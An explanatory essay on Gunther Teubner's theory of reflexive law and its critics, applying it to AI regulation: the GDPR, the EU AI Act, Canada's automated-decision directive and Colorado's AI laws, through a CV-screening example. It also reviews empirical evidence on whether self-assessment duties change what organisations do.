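# Teubner's Reflexive Law and the Regulation of AI by Procedure

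## What is reflexive law, and what did its first critics say?

Reflexive law, a concept from the sociology of law, sets procedures, organisation and decision-making powers so that some part of society regulates itself, without prescribing the result. The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner proposed the concept in 1983, with contracts, trade unions and private associations in mind. Many of the rules that governments have since written for artificial intelligence take a similar form. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of certain systems to assess risks, keep documents and submit to checks, but leaves much of the substance to the developers. Teubner's theory is useful for asking what such duties can achieve, and so are the objections that other scholars raised almost at once.

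### The trouble with goal-driven law

Teubner's *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* began with the welfare state. Lawyers had inherited from the nineteenth century an ideal that the sociologist Max Weber called formal rationality, in which trained lawyers apply general rules by legal reasoning alone. Twentieth-century governments also used law to correct markets, run schools and distribute benefits. For each purpose, legislators picked a goal, wrote a programme and expected people to behave accordingly.

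Teubner doubted that a legislature or ministry could use law to steer social and economic life, which seemed to him too dense and contradictory for them to model well enough. In education and welfare, he argued, such law either had no effect or worked but destroyed traditional patterns of social life. Deregulation was the fashionable remedy, but Teubner wanted to keep regulating through law and change how it was done.

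Teubner explained the method with a disputed contract. A court applying formal law checks only whether certain general conditions hold, such as a "meeting of the minds", and ignores the bargain's social effects. Under substantive law, legislatures and courts set or alter the terms themselves to get a particular outcome. Under reflexive law, lawmakers shape the bargaining process. They try to even out the parties' bargaining power and make them take account of effects on outsiders, then let them agree on whatever they like. A lease, which is not Teubner's example, shows the difference. A judge applying formal law would check that landlord and tenant both consented. A legislature using substantive law would cap the rent. A legislature using reflexive law might require the landlord to negotiate with a tenants' association, and would accept the resulting rent.

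So reflexive law is still a form of intervention. Unlike formal law, it does not take the existing distribution of power as given. It only stops short of dictating the result.

Teubner drew the idea of reflexive law from earlier theorists. The Berkeley scholars Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick had argued in 1978 that rigid formal law was giving way to "responsive law", which pursues purposes and invites participation. Teubner thought they had conflated the pursuit of results with the design of institutions that regulate themselves, and he favoured the second. From the philosopher Jürgen Habermas he took the claim that modern societies no longer share ultimate grounds for their norms, so fair procedure itself has to confer legitimacy. From the sociologist Niklas Luhmann he took the view that society consists of subsystems, such as the economy, science, politics and law, which each work by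 their own logic and cannot control one another. If no central authority can integrate the subsystems, each has to restrain itself. For that it needs what Luhmann called a reflexion structure, an arrangement that makes it examine and limit its effects on the others. On Teubner's account, the task of reflexive law is to foster such structures.

Collective bargaining was Teubner's clearest case. Labour law shapes how unions and employers organise, sets rules for how they negotiate, and widens or narrows what each side may decide. It is meant to balance their power, and it controls wages and hours only indirectly.

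Teubner's treatment of private organisations is the part of his work closest to AI rules. He thought courts and agencies were reaching the limits of what they could control from outside. He proposed legal structures that would force organisations, including corporations, mass media and educational institutions, to bring outside conflicts into their own decision-making, so that effective internal controls could replace outside intervention. Rules that require an AI developer to run its own risk-management process recognisably descend from this proposal. Regulatory scholars call such rules management-based regulation. Company lawyers of the 1980s were not receptive to Teubner's idea. In *My Numerous Detours*, Teubner (2024) recalls that his attempts to give corporate social responsibility a legal basis met "an icy silence" from his German colleagues.

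Teubner also conceded that decentralised self-regulation "necessarily fails" where inequalities of power and information can persist despite attempts to correct them. He called consumer protection, one of his own examples, shaky. Governments had tried to build up consumers as a counterweight to producers, as labour law had done for workers, but the attempt had not gone well. As a fallback, he suggested that courts could use broad standards such as good faith to work out what a fair process of self-regulation would have produced. He admitted that this could easily decay into moralising, and that nobody yet knew whether judges had the knowledge or the procedures for it.

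### Blankenburg: more rules, and more ways round them

Teubner proposed reflexive law and also hypothesised that it might become the dominant form of law in complex societies. Erhard Blankenburg, an empirical sociologist, prepared a reply for a conference in Madison, Wisconsin, in July 1983, and published it as *The Poverty of Evolutionism* (Blankenburg, 1984). In it, he denied that any such evolution was under way. He thought legal history looked more like a cycle, in which lawyers formalise the law and then drift back to substantive standards.

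Blankenburg allowed that procedural rules might be growing more common, but he said they added to substantive rules rather than replacing them. In his account, legislators turn to procedure when they enter a field that they cannot yet regulate in detail, and the detail comes later in two ways. Procedures give people something to contest in court, so judges build up precedents. They also give discretion to supervising agencies and participatory bodies, which are eager to fill the gaps with detailed rules of their own. He called procedural regulation "a step in the door" for more law. He also suspected that many of the recent innovations did more to encourage new ways of avoiding the law than to improve compliance.

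He also did not think the technique was new. Frederick the Great wanted the Prussian General Law of the eighteenth century to be precise enough to put many advocates out of work, but it left a great deal to decentralised decision-makers, which made it reflexive by Teubner's criteria. It also reinforced the privileges of the guilds and treated the gentry's traditional rule over the rural population as a kind of local public law. This is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who hopes that self-regulation will be fair.

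Blankenburg then went through Teubner's examples one by one. Workers, not lawmakers, had brought about collective bargaining. They used strikes, slow-downs and boycotts, often in defiance of the law, to force employers to negotiate, and legal procedure came afterwards to contain the conflict. In his own research on German labour courts, he found mixed results. Social Democrats and trade unions had created these courts in the 1920s, and the later legislation on dismissal was meant to protect jobs. In practice, most cases came from people who had already lost their jobs, and the remedy was usually money. But in larger firms the threat of a lawsuit helped to enforce labour law and led companies to write more detailed internal rules.

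Blankenburg could not see what reflexive law had contributed to consumer protection. Product-testing bodies such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest get their influence from publicity, and the law mostly requires them to be careful about what they publish. He was equally unconvinced about private organisations. Organisations under outside pressure do set up advisory and participatory boards, but he argued that a board's membership and powers determine whether it makes the organisation more responsive or merely absorbs protest. Critics of school regulation in Germany maintained that such bodies had served to deflect protest.

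The history of the strike does little to weaken Teubner's argument, because he had claimed that law shapes collective bargaining, not that law created it. But it does show that the workers' power did not come from procedure, and Teubner's best example may depend on that power. The objection about advisory boards is more serious, because it concerns the device on which his plan for organisations relies.

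### Teubner's reply

Teubner (1984) replied in the same issue of the *Law & Society Review* with *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, which rebuilt his argument on a theory from biology rather than answering point by point. The 1983 article had used "self-reference" to mean that law changes only in response to its own impulses, even when outside events prompt them. The rejoinder replaced this with autopoiesis, the property of a system that produces its elements from its own elements. In law, the elements are legal acts. A court's decision is valid because it follows a rule, and the rule is valid because courts apply it. Politics and religion can influence this circle only after someone has translated them into legal terms.

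The regulation scholar Colin Scott gives an example in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*. A legislature attaches criminal penalties to a regulatory rule to stop some practice. When a case reaches a criminal court, the judges apply the principles of criminal law, which require the prosecution to prove intent and to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The legislature's purpose carries no weight there, and applying those principles strictly often conflicts with it.

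If the economy, science and education are closed in the same way, legislators are wrong to assume that a goal, once turned into a programme, leads directly to changed behaviour. Law can only stimulate the self-regulation of other systems from outside, without controlling what happens inside them.

Teubner drew on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to explain how anyone could regulate on those terms. He described law and the social systems it regulates, such as politics or the economy, as "black boxes" to one another. (The phrase did not refer to AI models.) Each one's inputs and outputs are visible to the other, but the process that connects them is not. The regulator should therefore stop trying to look inside and attend to the exchange between the two. Over repeated dealings it learns how the other side tends to respond, so the relationship becomes predictable even though the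 interior stays hidden. This works only if the regulator can see the outputs, a condition Teubner did not dwell on.

Teubner replied directly to Blankenburg on two points. First, he said he had never predicted less law. He expected legalisation to continue and hoped only that its quality would change. Second, he said that not every procedural rule is reflexive. He agreed that procedure is as old as law but considered the point trivial. For him, the interesting task was to specify which kinds of procedure suit systems that nobody can direct from outside.

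The first reply succeeds because the restraint Teubner recommended in 1983 concerned what law decides, and a legal system can exercise that restraint while the volume of rules grows. He kept to this position in 1987, when, as Scott reports, he argued that proceduralization, the shift from rules about results to rules about how people decide, would redirect the growth of law for the better without ending it.

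The second reply is weaker. Teubner identified the task of distinguishing reflexive procedures from others but did not carry it out. Without a test, a defender of the theory can say that any procedure that fails was never reflexive, so no evidence could count against the theory. He also did not contest Blankenburg's treatment of the examples, and he did not discuss boards that absorb protest. He could have drawn a better answer from his own earlier article, which said that internal structures should make an organisation sensitive to its outside effects, because an observer could at least check whether they do.

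### Three ways to fail

The theory's best-known product is the regulatory trilemma, which Teubner set out in *After legal instrumentalism?* (1984), a working paper he reprinted in his collection *Dilemmas of law in the welfare state* (1986). He argued that regulation will fail in one of three ways if it ignores the autonomy of law and of the system it regulates.

The law may fail to change behaviour because the rule does not connect with how the other system works. Blankenburg describes an example from British labour law, though for a different purpose. The Industrial Relations Act of the early 1970s tried to channel disputes between unions and employers into legal procedures. The unions boycotted them, and the government had to withdraw the Act.

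The law may instead take effect but damage what it regulates. Scott's example is a utility, such as electricity or water, whose regulator and companies settle most questions by negotiation. When the government opens the market and new firms arrive, the old understanding breaks down. Disputes go to lawyers, and judges settle them by the general principles of contract and administrative law, which have little to do with what the sector needs. Blankenburg recounts Habermas's example of care for the poor, which loses the personal relationship that had been part of its value once it becomes a set of enforceable legal claims.

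In the remaining case, the damage is to law itself. When judges have to solve a utility's economic problems with private law, they are applying it to unfamiliar matters. As Scott summarises Teubner, the danger is that private law fragments or blends with norms from elsewhere. In Teubner's own terms, reproduced in the Krimpedia wiki entry *Trilema regulatório*, politics or the regulated field "captures" the law, which becomes "politicized", "economized" or "pedagogized".

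The trilemma is useful for classifying regulatory failures after they happen, but much less useful beforehand. A legislator can learn from it that a rule should fit the inner workings of the regulated system, but will learn little about how to tell whether a particular draft does. Scott cites the theory's weakness at prediction as one reason it is so hard to promote as a policy tool.

### Luhmann's objection

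Luhmann was the most awkward critic, since the theory of closed systems was largely his. In *Einige Probleme mit „reflexivem Recht“* ("Some problems with 'reflexive law'"), Luhmann (1985) accepted that the closure of other systems limits what law can do to them. But law is a closed system too, and closed systems can regulate only themselves. He wrote that theory had not solved the problem of how one closed system could regulate another.

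Luhmann made the point more sharply in 1992, writing that reflexive law "can only be self-reflexive law" (quoted in Ubilla 2024, *Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms*). His example was the legal concept of an action, which lawyers use to decide who is liable for what. Lawyers may realize that this concept fits poorly with how other systems understand their own conduct, and courts may develop a better one. But nothing guarantees that the new concept will in turn influence people's thinking or society. In his view, making law more sensitive to its surroundings is already a great achievement, and no one should count on more.

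Luhmann also worried about overload. On his account, law exists to keep certain expectations stable even when someone disappoints them. For example, a creditor is still entitled to the money after the debtor fails to pay. If law keeps revising itself to suit the facts of every field it touches, it may lose the ability to keep such expectations stable.

John Paterson, a legal scholar who had worked with Teubner, replied in 2006 that the question was an empirical one. Ubilla agrees, and argues that a legal system can learn without understanding itself as one closed system among others. It does need occasions for learning, and legislatures have them when they revise a law and see evidence of earlier regulatory failures. Whether they learn from that evidence varies from case to case. On overload, Ubilla argues that a new, more flexible legal form operates among older rules that remain unchanged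 and can keep expectations stable. Ubilla's own example is a property right for environmental conservation that Chile has enacted.

This answers about half of the objection. Luhmann was right that law cannot directly control what happens inside a company or a laboratory, and Teubner came to agree. By 1993 he was describing regulation through law as "extremely indirect" and rather uncertain. But a law without guaranteed effects might work most of the time or hardly ever, and systems theory cannot settle which without empirical study.

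### Three questions to ask of a law

Teubner did not set a test himself, but one interpretation of his argument and the objections to it gives a checklist of three questions.

One test is whether the law creates a body inside the organisation that can change its decisions. This follows from Teubner's plan to replace outside intervention with effective internal control, and it takes account of Blankenburg's warning about boards that absorb protest. A committee that can delay a product or send it back for redesign would pass, but an officer who writes assessments, even thorough ones, that nobody has to act on would not.

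The black-box argument depends on outsiders being able to observe results. A regulator that cannot see inside a company can still learn from the results, but a file showing that the company followed its own procedure is a poor substitute for knowing what happened to the people its product affected. Paterson and Ubilla's answer to Luhmann also requires observable results, since settling an empirical question takes observations.

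Teubner's text gives less consistent support for asking whether the people affected by decisions have any power in the process. He wrote that the main goal in private organisations was neither to equalise power nor to increase individual participation, and a company could cite him to defend a purely internal system of control. But the reflexive approach to contracts begins by evening out bargaining power, collective bargaining works because unions can strike, and he conceded that self-regulation fails where inequalities of power and information resist correction. People who never learn that a system has assessed them, or who cannot contest its decision, are in a weaker position than the consumers whose situation led him to call his own example shaky.

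## How far do data protection and AI laws follow the model?

A company in the EU that receives thousands of job applications might buy a tool that scores each candidate's CV and passes the highest-scoring candidates to a recruiter. Two EU laws would apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what the employer does with applicants' data. The AI Act of 2024 governs the tool and places most duties on the vendor that built it. Canada and Colorado have tried other designs.

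### The GDPR: the employer assesses itself

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the employer. Article 5 lists principles, such as fairness, accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following them and being able to prove it, a duty known as accountability. Article 24 requires the controller to take "appropriate" measures, judged partly by the risk to people. Article 25, on data protection by design, applies the same duty from the moment the controller chooses its system. For the CV tool, the employer decides whether that means removing names and photographs before scoring.

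Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. It specifically covers systematic and extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions, so a tool that determines who gets an interview is very likely to need one. The employer has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and say how it will address them. It must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek applicants' views "where appropriate". In practice, the employer decides when that is.

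If the assessment shows a high risk that the employer cannot reduce, Article 36 requires the employer to consult the national data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. But this duty depends on the employer's own conclusion, so an employer that records that its countermeasures are sufficient does not have to consult the authority.

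Reuben Binns, in *Data protection impact assessments: a meta-regulatory approach* (2017), reads the assessment as meta-regulation, which is public supervision of an organisation's self-regulation. On that reading, the authority supervises an employer's process for deciding how to screen CVs but leaves the decision to the employer. This is close to what Teubner wanted from company law.

Quelle (2018), in *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation*, examines the "risk-based approach" behind these articles, under which organisations adjust the law's requirements to the risks they create. The approach was meant to get beyond box-ticking. Quelle thinks it could protect people's rights better if controllers and authorities handle it well, but it relies on controllers to work out what better compliance would be. She notes that the EU regulators' guidelines on impact assessments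 do not explicitly require a controller to weigh the whole operation against the harm to the people affected, although the Belgian authority asks for this.

However, as Quelle notes, some GDPR duties require a definite result whatever the circumstances, including the level of risk. For example, applicants can demand a copy of their data. Article 22 also restricts significant decisions made by machine alone. Where it permits them, it generally gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This helps applicants whom the tool rejects automatically, but it may not help if a recruiter makes the final choice, even from a list the tool has drawn up.

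### The AI Act: the vendor sets its own thresholds

Euronews (2025) lists CV analysis among the uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, along with evaluating exams and assessing loan applications. Article 9 requires a risk management system for the whole life of the product. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the vendor must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are, including under foreseeable misuse. It must add what it learns from monitoring the tool in use to this assessment, and then take measures against the risks.

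Suppose the CV tool marks down candidates with career gaps and so disadvantages women who took time off to raise children. The vendor must first try to remove or reduce this effect through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for what it cannot eliminate, and give the employer information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance, but the Act does not specify which ones. A vendor could compare the shares of men and women the tool selects, or check whether its scores predict job performance equally well for both, and a tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

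Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the wording leaves open who makes that judgement. Since the vendor runs the system, it judges first, and an authority may disagree later. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written before the law was final, favoured amendments from the European Parliament that tied acceptability more clearly to reasonableness. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes linking acceptability to an established safety principle, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Such a test would give authorities grounds to challenge a vendor that had ignored a cheap fix, but it would not settle how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

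One reason for leaving this open is that bias and loss of autonomy call for judgements about fairness and cannot be measured in the way that food or environmental hazards can, as Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) point out in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*. In their account, EU digital law therefore assesses risk against constitutional values, partly to counter the power of large technology firms. But it also transfers much of the responsibility for protecting those values to private companies. In the CV example, the company that profits from selling the tool also judges whether it is fair enough to sell.

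The European Commission's *Article 17* also requires the vendor to have a quality management system with thirteen parts, including test procedures, data management, record-keeping, incident reporting and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. None of the thirteen parts gives managers or staff the power to stop a release. The vendor must put the whole system in writing, in proportion to its size.

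### Who checks the tool, and who asks the applicants

Before sale, the tool needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a vendor of biometric systems must bring in an outside body if it has not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. For the other uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the vendor does the assessment itself, whether or not it has followed any standard. Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the vendor to verify its own quality system and examine its technical documentation. The Commission can extend outside checks to these uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough outside assessors are available.

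Public authorities can investigate the tool once it is on the market, and national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the vendor's documentation through those authorities. These powers are a real check, though they depend on someone having a reason to use them.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some of the organisations that use high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists these as public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems, so an ordinary private employer is not covered. A city council using the same CV tool would have to describe how and how often it used the tool, who might be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff would oversee the tool and what would happen if the harm occurred. It would then have to send the results to the authority. The article does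 not require the council to consult applicants, and it does not expressly forbid using the tool after a bad finding.

The private employer has lighter duties under the AI Act. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell workers' representatives and applicants that the tool is in use. An applicant whom the decision seriously harms can ask for an explanation under Article 86. Applicants may therefore learn something after a rejection, but neither the vendor nor the employer has to consult them while the tool is being designed or chosen. The GDPR's qualified duty to seek their views comes closest to requiring this.

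### Bans, and a later start for everything else

Article 5, by contrast, forbids certain practices outright, and no assessment can make them lawful. For instance, if the vendor added a feature that inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace would apply, with exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

Even here, newer provisions contain some self-regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final form of the "Digital Omnibus" that the Commission proposed in November 2025, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Providers may not supply a system meant to produce such material. If a system has another purpose but can foreseeably produce it, the ban applies only if the provider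 lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Whether a general image generator is prohibited therefore depends partly on how its provider manages risk.

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for recruitment tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. High-risk systems covered by EU product legislation, such as that on toys and lifts, have until 2 August 2028. Older systems also have a generous exemption. A vendor that lawfully sells even one copy of the CV tool before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

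### Canada: a score that triggers duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, binds federal departments but not private companies. A department that wanted to use the CV tool would first complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some answers raise the department's risk score, such as those about the effect on people's rights and livelihoods, how reversible a decision is, and where the data comes from. Other answers earn points for mitigation measures, such as consultation and testing for bias. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15%.

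The result places the system in one of four levels, and the duties increase with the level. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Expert review is required from the second level up, and a system at the fourth needs the Treasury Board's approval. The department must publish its results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

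This leaves less discretion than the EU's impact assessments do once the questions have been answered. A department that finds a very high impact cannot then decide for itself that no further safeguards are necessary. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and its answers about mitigation can move a system just above the boundary between two levels down to the lower one. Publication helps because outsiders can at least dispute the answers.

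### Colorado: from self-examination to individual rights

Colorado's 2024 act combined a goal with procedures. Employers and other users of high-risk AI had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. They also had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments, tell people about the system and offer an appeal. Following these procedures created a presumption that a company had taken reasonable care, so it could use evidence of its process to defend itself against a charge that it had not.

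The Colorado law never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts that the state moved the start date from February to June 2026, amid industry criticism and a federal lawsuit, and that the attorney general then said he would not enforce the law that summer. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court had also temporarily blocked enforcement. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The sponsor of both laws told CBS News (2026) that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

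The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The remaining provisions are mostly rights for the individual. An employer must give notice that it uses the CV tool and, within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then have factual errors corrected and ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the decision, who does not simply defer to the tool.

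These rights have limits. The employer must provide a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An applicant can correct a wrong graduation date but cannot demand a correction of the score. More importantly, each applicant sees only their own decision. If the tool marks applicants down for career gaps, a hundred rejected women might each get an explanation and a review, and the law would still not require the employer to look for the pattern, although the 2024 act would have.

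| Law | What the law fixes | What the organisation decides | Who checks before use | Whether applicants are heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Principles, the impact assessment, some individual rights | Which measures are appropriate; whether a high risk remains | The authority, if the employer reports a high risk it cannot reduce | Beforehand "where appropriate"; later through access and limited rights to contest |
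| AI Act | Steps of risk management; written quality system | Metrics, thresholds and, at first, what risk is acceptable | The vendor | Not beforehand; an explanation afterwards in some cases |
| Canada (federal departments) | Questions, scoring and the duties at each level | The answers | Expert reviewers from the second level; the Treasury Board at the fourth | Through a challenge afterwards |
| Colorado from 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction, review | Whether and how to test for bias | No outside body | After a rejection |

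### Which parts are reflexive?

These laws do not use Teubner's categories, so sorting them this way is a matter of interpretation. It works better for single provisions than for whole laws.

Article 9 of the AI Act has the best claim to be reflexive. The vendor has to study the tool's effects on other people and change the product in response, and the tool does not meet the conditions for sale if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The GDPR's impact assessment also qualifies when combined with prior consultation, because an outside authority can then act on the employer's findings. Both give affected people little power, since job applicants have no equivalent of a strike to use against a vendor they have never heard of.

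Articles 17 and 27 are procedural but not clearly reflexive. A vendor can have all thirteen parts of a quality system, and a council can complete its rights assessment, without changing any of their decisions. The system and the assessment could still be useful as records that an authority can later inspect. Canada's scheme does better here because a high score has consequences that the department did not choose. Colorado's new law lets applicants be heard only after the decision, and it does little to make the employer examine its own conduct.

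The substantive rules are the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act and the GDPR duties that require a fixed result. Colorado's abandoned duty to prevent discrimination had a substantive aim, but its presumption of reasonable care would have let companies meet the duty largely by following procedures.

### Do technical standards bring the detail back?

Blankenburg predicted that detailed rules would follow procedural ones. For the AI Act, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, are writing much of this detail. Under Article 40, a vendor that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

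The first such standard, on quality management, was published in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It gained its legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Others are still drafts.

The delay supports Blankenburg's case. The European Union's amending regulation gives late standards and late national authorities as main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, and says that companies faced a heavier burden than expected. But the order was different here, because legislators put off the law until more of the detail was ready. EU legislators also told the Commission to issue further guidelines. In Colorado, the attorney general must write rules clarifying the new rights by the day they take effect.

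So far, though, the detail is mostly about procedure. A draft of the quality standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, explains that "quality" can be understood as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. That helps a vendor organise its work but does not define a fair CV score. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is more substantive, with objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard achieves its purpose. Such criteria are easier to set for security than for fairness.

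If later standards set limits on bias, it will matter who wrote them, much as the membership of advisory boards mattered to Blankenburg. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the drafting process is. To speed it up, the standards bodies decided that a draft with a positive result at the public comment stage could skip the formal vote. In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC calls this measure exceptional and temporary, and promises to deal with the comments in the next version. If a trade union objected to a draft's treatment of job applicants, the standard could therefore be published before the objection was considered.

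## Do duties to assess one's own risks change what organisations do?

An employer that has to assess its own CV-screening tool can learn more about it than a regulator could, as supporters of management-based regulation stress. But the employer also has more reason to find the tool harmless, as critics stress. The evidence comes mostly from pollution, employment and privacy law, and more recently from a New York City law on hiring software.

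### When to leave the planning to companies

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the standard case for such duties in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can prescribe a technique, such as a particular filter on a chimney. It can limit the result, such as the amount of smoke. Or it can require the company to study its own operations and write a plan for reducing the harm, which is management-based regulation. Prescribing a technique works well when companies are alike enough for one solution to suit them all, and limiting results works well when the regulator can measure them at reasonable cost. Management-based regulation has the advantage when companies differ widely and results are hard to measure. One of their examples was food processing, where plants vary widely and inspectors cannot test every item for contamination.

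Coglianese and Crum (*Leashes, not guardrails*, 2025) argue that AI fits this description. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, and they keep changing. A simple prohibition can fail, for example if a law forbids developers to use race as a variable but a model still uses postcodes as a proxy for it. The ban may also stop the developer from finding and correcting the bias. Coglianese and Crum want companies to identify possible harms, test for them, monitor the system in use and open their records to regulators or outside auditors. They compare this to a leash, which gives a dog room to move but protects people only while someone holds it.

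They allow for fixed rules where a danger is well understood. A rule could, for example, require a chatbot to give a crisis line to a user who asks about self-harm. They also concede that without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions" and produce plans only for show.

### Factories and oil platforms

Fourteen US states required manufacturers to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, generally without obliging them to carry out the plan. Lori Bennear, in *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared how toxic releases changed in states with and without such laws, which helps to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. Plants under a planning duty cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others, but the effect faded after about six years.

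This is good evidence that a duty to plan can change conduct even when the law prescribes no result. The effect faded, perhaps because managers had used up the cheap improvements in the first few years, or because planning had turned into routine. The figures come from the plants' own reports to a federal register, so some of the fall could reflect changes in how plants counted. Coglianese and Crum cite a second encouraging case, a 2017 study in which Minor and Parrett found fewer foodborne illnesses after the US government required juice producers to plan for safety.

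Research on North Sea oil and gas comes closer to Teubner's concerns. *Legal Regulation and Communicative Couplings* (1997) reports on fieldwork between 1989 and 1991 into how authorities and companies decided what risk was acceptable on offshore installations. The researchers studied how the two sides wrote detailed rules, discussed projects and carried out audits. They used systems theory to ask how law and the economy could connect if each is closed to the other, and concluded that the connection may develop into a new independent system, with consequences for regulation and democracy.

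Teubner had hoped that repeated dealings would let a regulator learn how a company responds. The North Sea research suggests that officials and company engineers may come to understand one another very well, but in a shared language that workers and the public cannot easily follow. The study examined their interaction, not accident rates, so it cannot show whether the installations became safer.

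### How compliance turns into display

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the most detailed account of how such duties fail. Her thesis, legal endogeneity, is that courts and regulators come to accept regulated organisations' own ideas of what compliance means. She developed it from US employment law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016).

The process starts with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but gave little detail on what counted as discrimination or how to prevent it. Employers turned to personnel specialists and lawyers, who recommended written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. As these spread, they came to look like the normal way to obey the law. Managers then recast legal rights as management problems. They might treat a discrimination complaint as a personality clash and resolve it without deciding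 whether anyone had broken the law. Blankenburg had similarly warned that internal boards can absorb protest.

In the last step, employers' lawyers present the policies and procedures in court as signs of fair treatment, and judges accept them without examining whether they work. By then the organisations have helped to define the law meant to restrain them.

Edelman and four colleagues tested this last step in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' internal structures more often over time. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory required them to rule on something they could not observe directly. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave some of this deference a formal basis. An employer can now defend itself against certain harassment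 claims by showing that it took reasonable care, for instance by setting up a complaint procedure, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure.

The data are strong evidence of what judges accepted but weaker evidence of what happened at work. Most disputes never reach a written opinion, and some of the procedures that judges trusted may have deserved that trust. Edelman was not writing about AI laws, but her finding matters for them. In her history, deference to company procedures took decades to develop, whereas Colorado's legislators wrote such deference into their 2024 act from the start, through the presumption of reasonable care.

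In *Between Truth and Power* (2019), the Georgetown legal scholar Julie Cohen describes a broader change that she calls managerialism, in which legal duties become management tasks such as audits, metrics and compliance reports. Regulators adopt the same methods. Private specialists do much of the work, largely out of public view, and these methods favour harms that can be counted. A report on a CV tool, for example, can easily include its selection rates but not the humiliation of being judged by a machine.

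Ari Waldman found that Edelman's process also occurs in privacy law. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed people who handle privacy compliance. He described companies that treated impact assessments, policies and training largely as a paper trail. Some had reduced the assessment to a short form or bought software to complete it. For an earlier study, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers who seldom dealt with their company's privacy office and thought of privacy mainly as data security or as a notice to users.

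A company can assess its risks sincerely without asking whether it should use the technology at all. Kaminski (2023) argues in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI laws built around impact assessments leave little room for that question and assume that the company should use the technology once it has fixed the faults. Giraudo, Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri (2024) argue in *Competing Legal Futures* that co-regulation relies too much on companies' goodwill and rewards those that stall. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not measure how companies behave.

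### Privacy officers with influence

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), based on interviews with corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found the strongest privacy offices in the United States and Germany, where senior privacy officers had access to top management and their staff inside business units could influence a product before its release. In France and Spain, privacy staff focused more on meeting formal requirements.

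The American result is surprising, because the United States had no general privacy statute for companies. The Federal Trade Commission relied on a broad power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and companies could not be sure what the agency would act against. State laws also required them to tell customers about data breaches, which made failures public, so a privacy officer who could anticipate trouble was valuable. In Germany, the law required many companies to appoint an independent data protection officer, and elected works councils could bargain over technology that monitored staff.

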